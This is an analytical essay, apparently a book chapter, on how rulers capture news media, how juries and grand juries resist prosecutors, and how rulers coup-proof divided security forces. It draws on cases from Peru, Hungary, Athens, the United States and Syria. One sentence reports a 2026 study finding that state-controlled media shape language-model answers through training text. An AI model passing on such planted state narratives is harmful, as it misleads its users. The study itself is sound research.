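Common ownership is the simplest way around the problem. If one company owns all seven outlets, no rival can profit from its silence, and it gives up the $10 million only once, so the ruler pays $10 million instead of $70 million. Readers still see seven titles. In November 2018, owners friendly to Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, and his government exempted the deal from competition review.

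State advertising lowers τ, the ruler's cost of giving an owner one dollar of benefit. A cash bribe is risky and uses money the ruler could have kept, but taxpayers pay for a road safety campaign, and placing it in a friendly newspaper is usually legal. If τ is 20 cents, giving seven owners $10 million each in benefits costs the ruler $14 million. Rafael Di Tella and Ignacio Franceschelli (2011), in "Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals", studied Argentina's four main newspapers from 1998 to 2007. An increase of one standard deviation in a month's government advertising was associated with about a quarter of a front page less coverage of corruption scandals that month. The government may have been rewarding papers that were already quiet, but even then editors would have learned that avoiding scandals brought in advertising.

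Governments can more easily reward media owners who have other businesses. Until 2003 the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers, and Besley and Prat note that a carmaker can profit from limits on Asian imports or subsidies for new cars. They expect state-owned outlets to be the easiest to influence and private companies with many shareholders the hardest, though safeguards like the BBC's governance can protect state-owned outlets.

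Broadcasters usually need a licence, so a ruler can threaten them as well as pay them. An owner who would earn $10 million from the story but lose a licence worth $8 million will accept $2 million to keep quiet. The threat is weaker when the story is likely to bring the ruler down, because he cannot revoke a licence once he is out of office. Exclusive interviews are even less useful as a bribe, because an interview that goes to all seven outlets isn't exclusive, and each of them may prefer to break the story.

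A ruler can also put pressure on the companies that distribute outlets' work, such as printers, cable operators or social media platforms. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that social media and video networks are now the main source of news for 30 percent of people in the Reuters Institute's latest international survey, up from 22 percent five years ago, and that 12 percent rely on them entirely. The institute's researchers think part of the growth came from Meta's decision to show more news on Facebook. A company that can increase how much news people see can presumably reduce it too. However, people still get their news from several competing platforms, so a ruler would have to win over more than one.

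### Montesinos's receipts and videotapes

Vladimiro Montesinos, the Peruvian intelligence chief, kept records of whom he bribed, which few rulers do. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses his records from 1998 to 2000, when he was working to get President Alberto Fujimori a third term. Montesinos made people sign receipts and contracts, and he had the negotiations filmed. The tapes proved that the people he bribed were guilty too, so they could not safely turn against him. The tapes could also have destroyed Fujimori, so he could not dismiss Montesinos.

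| Check | Usual monthly bribe | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000 (all judges) |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Three largest private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million (all channels) |

McMillan and Zoido conclude that Montesinos typically paid a television owner about a hundred times as much as a judge or a politician. The comparison is approximate because they had no figures for 26 of the judges and could not be sure how often he paid the others. The ratio also depends on the channel, since Channel 4 received three times as much as Channel 2.

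Channel 2 agreed, for $500,000 a month, to let Montesinos review its news every day before broadcast and to keep candidates off the air unless he approved in writing. The contract set a penalty of 1 percent a day if he paid late. Montesinos could afford these prices because Peru had only five private broadcasters and, according to his bookkeeper, the intelligence service was taking in $8 million to $9 million a month by 2000. He also had cheaper methods. State advertising grew by 52 percent between 1997 and 1999, and media companies that owed taxes could work off the debt by running free government advertisements.

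### Whether a high price means a strong check

McMillan and Zoido infer from the size of the bribes that television was the strongest check on Fujimori's government. The larger bribes to television owners could instead reflect the owners' wealth, since a few thousand dollars a month could double or triple a judge's income but would hardly matter to an owner. McMillan and Zoido reply that the channels were heavily in debt, which should have made their owners easier to bribe.

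They attribute the difference mainly to bargaining power. After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition members, so anyone who asked for too much risked losing the deal to a colleague. He paid twelve to change parties and five more to stay in theirs and inform on the rest. He needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges. But he needed every widely watched channel, since any one could expose him, so each owner could demand more.

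This explains the prices well, but it makes them a poor measure of how much each check mattered. A bribe shows only the minimum that someone's cooperation was worth to the briber. Montesinos evidently valued television's silence at $3 million a month or more. He may have valued the judges' cooperation just as highly and paid less because they were easy to replace. In Besley and Prat's model, too, an outlet's price depends on the income it gives up, regardless of how much damage its story would do.

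The case of Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, suggests that Montesinos could gain control over a channel's news for far less money by bribing judges than by bribing its owner. In 1997 the channel reported that intelligence agents had been tortured and that Montesinos earned far more than his salary. Ivcher later said he had turned down $19 million to give the government a veto over his news programmes. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, which he needed in order to own a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders who supported Montesinos. The surviving receipts from two judges linked to the case add up to $11,000. Montesinos could hardly have repeated this with every channel, however, because the takeover set off demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation by the US House of Representatives.

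McMillan and Zoido accept that the checks depended on one another. They claim only that controlling television was useful to the government even without control of the judges, while controlling the judges was useless without control of television. The best evidence for this is how the government fell.

### The channel Montesinos did not buy

Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable news channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that one family had controlled since 1898, and the family may have cared too much about its reputation to sell. Montesinos may also have thought the channel too small to matter. He once dismissed *El Comercio*'s print run of 80,000 by comparing it with the two million people Channel 4 reached.

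On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played one of Montesinos's own tapes at a press conference. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, to join Fujimori's party. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and reminded them that they would fall with him. Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and soon the channels he had bought showed it too. McMillan and Zoido suggest that they could not ignore it because so many people had already seen or heard about it. Within weeks the government had collapsed, and Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan.

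In the model, a single report informs every voter, but Channel N could not inform them all by itself. When it had earlier broadcast a press conference by Alberto Andrade, an opposition presidential candidate, no other channel showed it, and Montesinos remarked that the event "never existed". The Kouri tape was different because it was proof, and because the other channels had little to gain from hiding it once people knew about it. Some newspapers were also still independent and would surely have reported the tape, so Channel N may have hastened the collapse more than it caused it.

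### Concentration and capture in 2026

*Independent by Exception* (Dragomir, 2026) classifies 588 media organisations with ties to a state, most of them publicly owned. Governments or their allies control 493 of them (83.8 percent), and 92.5 percent of those outside Europe. The survey leaves out most commercial media, so these percentages do not apply to the world's press as a whole. Concentration is also common among private owners. Reporters Without Borders found highly concentrated ownership in 46 countries, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *‘Economic fragility a leading threat’* (2025).

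CMPF (2026), a research centre at the European University Institute, ranks market concentration as the greatest risk to media pluralism in Europe. In 2025 only four EU countries had a separate procedure for assessing how a media merger would affect pluralism. Belgium's competition authority approved a merger that gives one group sole or joint ownership of every French-language printed daily in the country.

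A concentrated market does not always lead to political control. CMPF's *Denmark 2026* (2026) and *The Czech Republic 2026* (2026) report much lower political risks than market risks. In Albania, both kinds of risk are high. The country has many outlets, but CMPF's *Albania 2026* (2026) notes that a few families own the largest groups and also have businesses in heavily regulated industries, where a government can easily do them favours.

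| Country | Risk to market plurality | Risk to political independence |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 85% | 80% |
| Albania | 83% | 72% |
| Czech Republic | 74% | 35% |
| Denmark | 62% | 24% |

The pattern fits Besley and Prat's model if τ is high in Denmark and low in Albania. However, each score combines many indicators, and four countries are too few to prove much.

Hungary is harder to explain with the model, in which a ruler who has captured the press always wins re-election. CMPF's *Hungary 2026* (2026) describes how Orbán's government controlled most of the private media, filled the regulator with its own nominees and used state advertising to pressure the rest. Orbán won four elections in a row, but in April 2026 he lost heavily to Péter Magyar, a former ally who campaigned against corruption. Orbán's control was never complete, since independent news sites such as Telex and 444 kept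 publishing. Voters can also judge prices and hospitals without a newspaper. Magyar's government has since reorganised the state news agency, MTI. According to Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026), the reform writes editorial independence into law but also centralises control, which could help a future government capture the agency again.

### When rivals copy one another

In the example with seven outlets, all of them had the story. In practice, many outlets could not have found it themselves, because they mostly rewrite what others report. If only three of the seven employ investigative reporters, the ruler can keep the story secret by paying those three $30 million. When Besley and Prat let outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, they also found that the ruler bribes only those that have discovered something.

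News outlets that share an agency can all end up printing the same account. From 2011 MTI, Hungary's state news agency, gave its reports away free, so even outlets that disliked the government had a financial reason to print MTI's version of events, and competing agencies struggled to sell theirs. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that state-controlled media can also shape the answers of AI models through the text used to train them.

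Copying also reduces the reward for being first. If rivals copy a story so quickly that the outlet that broke it keeps only half the extra income, each outlet will accept $5 million, and the ruler can buy all seven for $35 million. Julia Cagé, Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud (2020), in "The Production of Information in an Online World", traced every story that French news media put online in 2013. A quarter of the stories appeared on another site within four minutes, often with much of the text copied. But outlets that produced original reports still tended to attract more visitors, so copying had not removed the reward altogether.

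Once a story is out, copying makes it much harder to suppress. The bought channels in Peru copied Channel N's coverage, and in 1972 newspapers across the United States printed the Associated Press report on the Tuskegee study. A ruler who faces competing outlets has to prevent the first report, because stopping the later ones is nearly impossible.

Competition can also make coverage more biased if outlets try to please readers who want their own side to look good. Such bias can help check power, since a newspaper whose readers detest the ruler loses more by protecting him. But its reports will achieve little if his supporters never read it or don't believe it.

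### What keeps silence expensive

Having several owners helps only if they are really separate. In Hungary, company records often did not reveal who ultimately profited from an outlet. Grippo's (2026) report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, *Growing threats to media pluralism and the independence of the media*, calls for public registers of the real owners. It also accepts that some concentration of ownership can keep news organisations alive in small markets. A merged newspaper that can pay its reporters may be a better check than two that cannot. Besley and Prat expected foreign owners to depend less on the government, but foreign owners are a less reliable safeguard than they hoped because they can sell. In 2025, the Swiss company Ringier sold most of its Hungarian business to a group close to Orbán.

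Separate revenue means income from many readers and advertisers, so no single customer can ruin an outlet by leaving. *El Comercio*'s finances allowed it to criticise Fujimori, while Peru's indebted channels took Montesinos's money. Public broadcasters need budgets that a government cannot easily cut when it dislikes a programme. Dragomir found that funding freezes and cuts were a major form of pressure on independent public media in 2026, in countries as different as Lithuania and Taiwan.

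The outlet that breaks a story must also earn enough from it that a ruler would have to pay a lot to keep it quiet. Low barriers to entry help because a newcomer with few readers has the most to gain from a scandal that established papers have ignored. But if most people read a summary on a platform that pays the outlet nothing, months of investigation may bring in very little, and a ruler can cheaply pay the outlet to drop the story.

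## Juries and selection by lot

Montesinos could bribe Peru's judges and television owners because he knew who they were and expected them to keep their posts. Jurors are harder to bribe in advance, because nobody knows who they will be until a court draws their names. They decide one case, or serve for a fixed term, and then go back to their ordinary jobs. A ruler has no promotion to offer them, and once they disband he has to start again with a new group. Choosing people by lot, which political theorists call sortition, produces this kind of independence by design.

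### How Athens made jurors hard to bribe

The Athenians of the fourth century BC filled most public offices by lot, although they elected their generals. About 6,000 citizens, all men over thirty, enrolled as jurors each year, and an important public case usually had a jury of 501. Earlier, each juror seems to have sat in the same court all year, so a litigant could find out who would hear his case. *The Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, names the general Anytus as the first man to bribe a jury.

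By the time of that work, the city assigned jurors to courts on the morning of the trial. Each juror handed in a ticket with his name on it. Officials slotted the tickets into rows on an allotment machine and dropped black and white dice down a tube at its side. Each die admitted or rejected a whole row. The admitted jurors drew letters that assigned them to courts, and each received a staff in his court's colour so that he could not enter a different one. Another draw assigned the presiding magistrates to courts. Jurors voted in secret, so a briber could not check how a juror had voted.

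A jury of about 500 condemned Socrates in 399 BC, and Plato reports that he would have gone free if thirty votes had changed. A friend who knew the jurors' names could have changed the verdict with thirty bribes. But if the court drew 501 jurors by lot from 6,000 men that morning, each man had only about one chance in twelve of sitting. The friend would have had to bribe some 360 men likely to vote against Socrates to reach thirty jurors on average, and one of the 360 would probably have talked.

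### Condorcet's theorem and shared evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave another reason to favour large juries. Suppose one of two verdicts is correct and each of n jurors, where n is odd, independently chooses it with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k jurors from n. If p is above one half, this chance rises with n and approaches certainty. With p = 0.55, a jury of 11 is right about 63 percent of the time, a jury of 101 about 84 percent and a jury of 501 about 99 percent. If p is below one half, adding jurors makes the verdict worse.

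Jurors' errors are almost never independent, even if the jurors never speak to one another, because they all hear the same witnesses. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security recording. Most jurors will get that case wrong, however many there are. Suppose the evidence is misleading in a tenth of cases, and that jurors are right 10 percent of the time in those cases and 60 percent of the time in the rest. Each juror is right 55 percent of the time overall. But a jury of 501 is right in only about 90 percent of cases, and a jury of 5,001 does no better.

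This is the problem of hard cases that Eckhardt and Lee found in software. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe it as a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions. In their account, jurors' errors can be independent only within a single trial, and in some trials most jurors will be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the accuracy of a very large jury approaches the probability that the facts favor the right verdict, plus half the probability that they favor neither verdict.

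An opinion leader can do similar damage. Suppose each of the other jurors copies the leader with probability f and otherwise decides alone, with probability p of being right. When the leader is wrong, each juror is right with probability (1 − f)p, so a large jury can outvote the leader only if f is below 1 − 1/(2p). For jurors who are right 60 percent of the time, that limit is one in six. If they copy more often, a huge jury is right as often as its leader.

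Deliberation can give jurors more information, but it also makes their votes less independent. One juror may know the street where the crime took place and another may understand the medical evidence, and by talking they each learn what the other knows. Because their votes then rest on the same information, they are more likely to agree, even when they are wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann think deliberation is beneficial on the whole, because better-informed jurors are more often right about the case in front of them. That seems correct when jurors exchange evidence, but less convincing when they defer to a confident speaker, who may win several votes without adding any information. Athenian jurors voted straight after the speeches, with no formal discussion, which limited such influence but also kept them from pooling what they knew.

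### How likely a grand jury is to indict

In the United States, the federal government cannot try anyone for a felony without an indictment from a grand jury, unless the defendant waives that right. Grand jurors decide only whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. A court summons 16 to 23 local people, and 12 of them must vote to indict, however many are present. Only the prosecutor presents evidence, and there is no defence lawyer. Lawfare notes that grand jurors can hear hearsay that trial jurors cannot. They also serve longer than trial jurors, meeting several times a month for months or even years, which gives prosecutors time to win their trust. Pew Research Center calculates in *What to know about federal grand juries* that in 2024 a session had nearly 20 jurors on average and indicted almost two people an hour.

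If a share s of the local jury pool would vote to indict in a given case, and jurors decide independently, Condorcet's formula with s in place of p and k starting at 12 gives the chance of an indictment.

| Share of the pool willing to indict | 16 jurors present | 20 jurors present | 23 jurors present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 45% | 89% | 98% |
| 60% | 17% | 60% | 84% |
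| 50% | 4% | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 0.5% | 6% | 16% |

If 20 grand jurors vote independently, lowering each juror's chance of voting to indict from 80 to 60 percent raises the chance of a refusal from 1 to 40 percent. An indictment needs 12 votes however many jurors attend, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Blocking an indictment takes five jurors when 16 are present and 12 when all 23 are. But jurors who discuss a case do not decide independently, so a closely divided group may end up almost unanimous in either direction.

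### The refusals of 2025 and 2026

Grand juries have refused to indict in several of the second Trump administration's most prominent cases. In August 2025, prosecutors in Washington failed three times to indict Sidney Reid for felony assault. She had been filming federal officers during an immigration arrest when she got into an altercation with them. Prosecutors charged her instead with a misdemeanour, which needs no grand jury, and a trial jury acquitted her in under two hours. In December, grand juries in Virginia twice declined to indict Letitia James, the New York attorney general, who had sued Trump for fraud. In February 2026, a Washington grand jury refused to indict six Democratic members of Congress over a video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders.

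By July 2026, Just Security had counted at least 18 publicly known cases of grand juries refusing to indict since Trump returned to office. It cites 6 refusals in more than 150,000 federal criminal matters in 2016, the last year for which the Justice Department published a figure. Two more refusals in late October 2026 brought the total since Trump's return to at least 20. Durkin Richer and Tucker (2026), in *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson*, report that on 27 October Washington jurors refused to indict Hutchinson, who had testified to Congress about Trump's conduct during the Capitol riot. Three days later, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026), jurors there refused to indict a person accused of voting in two places in 2024.

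The comparison with 2016 is misleading. Many of the 150,000 matters never reached a grand jury, so the number of people indicted that year, about 55,000, is a better basis for comparison. The 6 refusals in 2016 were also unusually few. Pew reports an average of 15 a year from 2007 to 2016, and Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a high of 23, in 2007. At the average rate, eighteen months would bring about 22 refusals, more than the 18 that Just Security found.

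But the two counts measure different things. Salky (2026), in *Criminal Case Tracker Observations on Year One*, explains that the official figures covered only refusals after which prosecutors brought no charges, so they would have left out Reid's case. The recent count includes only refusals that became public, and courts usually keep refusals secret. The refusal to indict the members of Congress came out only because someone told reporters. Federal courts in Washington and Chicago now require prosecutors to notify a judge of every refusal, which should eventually produce better figures.

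The concentration of refusals in one district is stronger evidence that something changed. Fifteen refusals a year across 94 federal districts would give an average district one about every six years. In Washington, grand jurors refused in at least eight cases in August and September 2025 alone. John Jones could not remember any refusals in his almost twenty years as a federal judge, according to The Washington Times (2026).

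### Weak cases or hostile jurors?

Many lawyers think grand juries are stopping cases that should never have reached them. Hockeimer and Gershel (2026) argue in *Grand Juries* that indictments used to be almost automatic because prosecutors first dropped their weak cases. Between 2020 and 2023, prosecutors declined 22 to 26 percent of the matters investigators referred to them. If political appointees now overrule that screening, jurors will see weaker cases and refuse to indict more often, even if the jurors have not changed.

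The other explanation is that refusals reflect local political opinion. Techdirt's *Welcome To The Resistance… Grand Juries?* reports that Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, blamed the public for them. Trump won less than 7 percent of the city's vote in 2024, and most of the other known refusals came from the Chicago area, Los Angeles and Virginia. The two Virginia refusals that Hockeimer and Gershel cite are weak evidence for their claim that the resistance is not confined to one kind of place, because Trump has lost Virginia in all three of his presidential campaigns.

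Lartey (2026), in *Why Some Jurors and Judges No Longer Trust Trump’s Justice Department*, cites an Associated Press finding that prosecutors won no felony convictions in the 12 protest cases that went before juries in four cities in 2025. But trial jurors come from the same local population as grand jurors and may share their politics, so verdicts cannot settle the question either.

Evidence from other people is more useful. Career prosecutors had reportedly found too little evidence to charge James before Trump's former lawyer Lindsey Halligan took over the case. In Chicago, body-camera footage contradicted some of the government's sworn accounts. Jurors also seem to have drawn distinctions that party loyalty does not explain. In September 2025, a Virginia grand jury indicted former FBI director James Comey on two counts and rejected a third.

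Both explanations are probably partly right. Weak evidence and distrust of the president each make fewer people willing to indict, and a modest drop from either cause can make a near-certain indictment doubtful. Seeing how grand juries handled equally weak cases in districts that voted heavily for Trump would help to separate the two explanations. But Salky could confirm refusals to indict in only three districts during the administration's first year, and any elsewhere may have stayed secret.

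### Ways around a jury

A prosecutor who fails to get an indictment can sometimes try again with a new grand jury. If half the pool is willing to indict and 20 jurors attend each time, the chance of success is 25 percent with one attempt and 58 percent with three. Prosecutors in Washington can also turn to the grand juries of the city's own court. After federal grand jurors refused to indict Kevontae Stewart on a gun charge, prosecutors obtained the indictment from a local grand jury, and the chief federal judge allowed it.

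Prosecutors also control most of what grand jurors hear. As CREW, a watchdog group, points out, they present the evidence, act as the jurors' legal adviser and draft the indictment. Just Security describes the case of six people who had protested outside an immigration facility in Broadview, near Chicago. The first grand jury presentation ended in a refusal to indict. The third produced an indictment, but the prosecutor had vouched for the strength of the case, spoken to jurors outside the grand jury room and excused a juror who disagreed. The government still needed twelve votes, but excusing the juror stopped him from persuading anyone else. After a judge ordered the transcripts disclosed, the government dropped the case.

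In October 2026 prosecutors tried to avoid a grand jury by charging Comey over an alleged leak in an "information", a document that only prosecutors sign. Vance (2026), in *Another Really Bad Day in Court for Trump*, suggests that they expected jurors to refuse. Goldsmith (2026), in *DOJ's Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser*, argues that the charge is invalid because the law required an indictment within ten years of the alleged offence. The grand jury remains a check in such a case only if judges enforce the indictment requirement.

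A ruler can also change who chooses the jurors. In 1681 a London grand jury refused to indict the Earl of Shaftesbury, an opponent of Charles II, for treason. The sheriffs, who chose the juries, were Shaftesbury's allies. The next year the king got his own supporters into those posts, and London juries then convicted several of his opponents. Drawing jurors at random would have kept both sides from choosing them, provided neither controlled the list of names.

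The Southern officials who kept Black citizens off the voter rolls also kept many of them off jury lists. In September 1955, an all-white jury in Tallahatchie County, Mississippi, took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy. In November, a grand jury in a neighbouring county declined to indict them for kidnapping, although they had admitted taking him from his great-uncle's house. They could not be tried for the murder again, and they then described the killing to a magazine for money. Tallahatchie County drew its jurors from registered voters, and no Black resident was registered. About 60 percent of the population was Black, so a jury of twelve residents picked at random would have had about a one in 60,000 chance of being all white.

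## How rulers divide their own security forces

Putting the courts and newspapers under one loyal person helps a ruler control them, but a general who commands all the troops can use them to remove the ruler. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, so many rulers divide their forces.

Coup-proofing is anything a government does to prevent a military coup. One of the most common forms is counterbalancing, in which the ruler keeps several armed forces outside one another's command so that none can seize power alone. The additional force may be a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a party militia, usually with its own recruits and often better pay. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains that such a force must report to the ruler outside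 the military chain of command and have access to the places that plotters would try to seize.

### How Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did it

Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, there were 55 coup attempts in Arab states, and half of them succeeded. Attempts then became rare in Iraq and Syria, which had been among the most coup-prone countries in the world. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, credits methods that both governments shared with Saudi Arabia's. All three governments gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and members of the ruler's own tribe or sect, built a second army, and had several security agencies watch the regular army and one another. They also trained regular officers well and funded all these measures.

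The second army needs to be strong enough to fight whatever disloyal troops are near the capital, but not to win a civil war. It also needs heavy weapons so that regular officers take it seriously. In the 1970s the Saudis moved the regular army to new military cities near the borders. They stationed much of the National Guard, which recruits from tribes with old ties to the royal family, between those cities and the capital. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein relied on the Republican Guard. After the Gulf War of 1991 he added a Special Republican Guard, whose job included protecting him from the Republican Guard.

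A ruler with only one security agency depends heavily on its chief. Iraq's ruling Baath Party learned this in June 1973, when its security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the government. Iraq then created several agencies with overlapping duties. Quinlivan compares this to a market with many sellers and one buyer, because an agency that fails to report a plot can expect a rival to report it.

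Quinlivan chose these three governments because they had survived, which makes coup-proofing look very effective. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that the number of coups declined, but a ruler's risk of being overthrown in one stayed constant over his longer time in office. A government's survival may also discourage plotters by itself. In the formal model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, officers who have seen a government survive earlier attempts conclude that it is strong, and each expects the others not to rebel. The guards may therefore have contributed less to these governments' survival than Quinlivan claims.

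### Why a second force can make a coup fail

Quinlivan argues that counterbalancing makes it harder for plotters to coordinate. Trained officers who expect to fight a guard will want more units on their side, and every additional unit means more conversations that an informer might overhear. If every pair of commanders has to reach an understanding, three commanders need three conversations and six need fifteen. If each conversation carries a 3 percent risk of exposure, the chance that someone discovers the plot rises from 9 to 37 percent.

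The other explanation is that counterbalancing gives some soldiers a reason to resist once a coup has begun. This matters because of how coups usually succeed. Singh's *Seizing Power*, which draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants, argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Officers therefore join the side they expect to win, whatever they think of the government. Plotters who seize the main radio station and announce that the army is with them can make it true, because officers who believe the announcement stop resisting. Australian Outlook notes that Singh calls this "making a fact", and that officers also go along because they fear starting a civil war.

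Members of a presidential guard have different interests. Suppose an ordinary officer cares only about ending up on the winning side. He joins a coup if he thinks it has more than a 50 percent chance of success. A guardsman has less to gain, because the new rulers may disband a force that existed to protect the old one. If joining a successful coup is worth only a quarter as much to him as helping to defeat it, he joins only if he thinks its chance of success, q, satisfies

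0.25 × q > 1 − q,

which means q must be above 80 percent. Plotters who convince everyone that they have a 70 percent chance will win over the ordinary officers but not the guard. Once the guard starts shooting, nobody can believe that the whole army supports the coup, and some of the ordinary officers may change sides.

### What De Bruin found

De Bruin tested these explanations with data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She compiled the data from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources, according to Duck of Minerva's interview with her, *6+1 Questions* (2021). Unlike many earlier researchers, she included rulers who had counterbalanced and still lost power.

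De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, reports that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance their security forces against one another. She also studied sixteen attempts closely, twelve of which failed, and concluded that resistance by some soldiers mattered much more than coordination problems.

In one of her cases, members of Kenya's air force seized the radio station in Nairobi in August 1982 and announced that they had overthrown President Daniel arap Moi. Loyal soldiers and a paramilitary police force, the General Service Unit, fought back. UCDP's *Kenya* records that the government crushed the coup within a day and arrested close to 3,000 people, including the entire air force. The broadcast failed to "make a fact" of the coup's success because other forces visibly opposed it. But regular army units did much of the fighting, so Moi might have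 survived without the General Service Unit.

The case studies may also understate the coordination problem. A plot that collapses because two commanders are afraid to talk to each other never becomes a coup attempt, so the sixteen cases would not include it. But if this happened often, rulers who counterbalanced should face fewer attempts, and De Bruin found no such reduction.

De Bruin found instead that creating a new force raises the odds of a coup attempt the following year. Officers may resent a rival that takes their money and status, or want to strike before it is ready. But a ruler who already expects a coup is more likely to create a guard, and The Strategy Bridge notes that she could not rule this out. The risk rose after rulers created militias and intelligence services, but not significantly after they created presidential guards or militarised police. Her case studies only partly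 fit this pattern. Rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba survived after creating paramilitary police, and Mali's ruler fell after creating a militia. But the army overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966 after he created a presidential guard.

A ruler may therefore be in more danger at first and safer later. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ruler faces a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt each year and that half of attempts succeed, so the annual risk of losing power in a coup is 2 percent. Creating a new guard doubles the chance of an attempt for one year but cuts the success rate to 30 percent. The risk rises to 2.4 percent in the first year, then falls to 1.2 percent.

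Comparing coup success rates can mislead because plotters choose when to strike. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza argues that they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. The success rate then measures how much risk they will accept rather than how well the government has protected itself. On that view, plotters facing a well-guarded ruler should wait for a better moment, which would reduce attempts but leave the success rate unchanged. De Bruin found the opposite, but they could both be right if officers who expect to lose influence to a new force accept worse odds than they otherwise would.

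Researchers disagree about how much counterbalancing achieves. In his own work on coups, the economist Gutmann was unimpressed by counterbalancing's ability to prevent them, and he wants to know whether De Bruin's result on coup success holds with other measures of counterbalancing. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers attempt it.

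A guard that resists can also turn a quick coup into a long war. De Bruin compares two coup attempts in the Dominican Republic. Officers removed the president without bloodshed in 1963, but an attempt in 1965 escalated into a civil war. Most coup attempts do not lead to civil war, but an armed counterweight makes it more likely.

### Syria's succession crisis of 1984

Counterbalancing worked for Hafez al-Assad, Syria's president, even though the danger came from one of the forces protecting him. After taking power in a coup in 1970, Assad created the Defence Companies to guard against another and put his brother Rifaat in command. By 1982 they had grown to four brigades in and around Damascus and received modern tanks before most of the army did.

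In late 1983 Assad fell seriously ill. He began to suspect that Rifaat, who had more troops in the capital than anyone else, wanted to take his place. By Quinlivan's account, the crisis then went as follows:

1. Assad called on other forces whose commanders had their own ties to him. On the night of 26 February 1984 the Special Forces and the Republican Guard deployed in Damascus, with parts of an armoured division in support.
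2. For about a month the two sides faced each other, and neither could move without starting a battle.
3. During the standoff, religious leaders of one Alawite community reportedly told their followers to leave the Defence Companies. Assad and many of his most trusted officers were Alawites too, so Rifaat could not count on the sect's loyalty to him alone.
4. On 30 March Rifaat ordered his troops into the capital in force. The brothers then met face to face, and Rifaat backed down.
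5. In late May Assad sent a planeload of senior officers to Moscow, including his brother. He later called the others home, but Rifaat went into exile in Geneva.
6. Assad reduced the Defence Companies to an ordinary army division on ordinary pay and moved some of their men to the forces that had supported him.

Rifaat needed the other commanders to believe he would win, but they had little reason to expect better treatment from him than from his brother Hafez. That fits De Bruin's explanation, although family loyalty and Hafez's recovery surely also mattered.

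In March 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration as president of Niger, the presidential guard stopped an attempted coup by soldiers, according to ADF's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023). In July 2023 the same guard, under the same commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained him. International IDEA reports that Bazoum had been planning to replace Tchiani. *How a mutiny became a(nother) coup* (McCullough and Sandor, 2024) describes some 350 guardsmen blockading the palace in what looked like a mutiny. The other forces had their own commanders, who could have ended the blockade but backed it. The army's leaders said they wanted to avoid bloodshed between the forces.

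### Can the divided forces check the ruler?

Rulers divide their security forces to protect themselves from coups, but the division could also restrain the rulers. If an army, a guard and a police force have different commanders, recruits and paymasters, a president who orders an abuse may have to persuade each force separately. Separate 2016 studies by Marianne Dahl and Philipp Lutscher linked coup-proofing to soldiers being more likely to defect during an uprising.

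Whether dividing the security forces helps a ruler depends on how many of them he needs. Suppose each force has a 50 percent chance of obeying an order to fire on protesters. A ruler with one army gets his way half the time. If he has three forces that decide independently, and any one of them could crush the protest, the chance that at least one obeys is 87.5 percent. He can ask them in turn, as a prosecutor can try one grand jury after another. But if protests have spread across the country and he needs all three, his chance is only 12.5 percent. Dividing the forces therefore makes a very large protest harder to crush and a small one easier, unless the forces that refuse are also willing to protect the crowd.

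The guard is probably much more likely to obey than the army. A ruler usually picks the guard's members for loyalty, often from his own ethnic group, and they have few of the local ties that make other soldiers hesitate. They may also fear what will happen to them if he falls. Quinlivan argues that Iraq's security agents had taken part in the government's crimes and so could not simply change sides. He mentions that when Kurdish rebels captured one prison, none of its 300 defenders survived.

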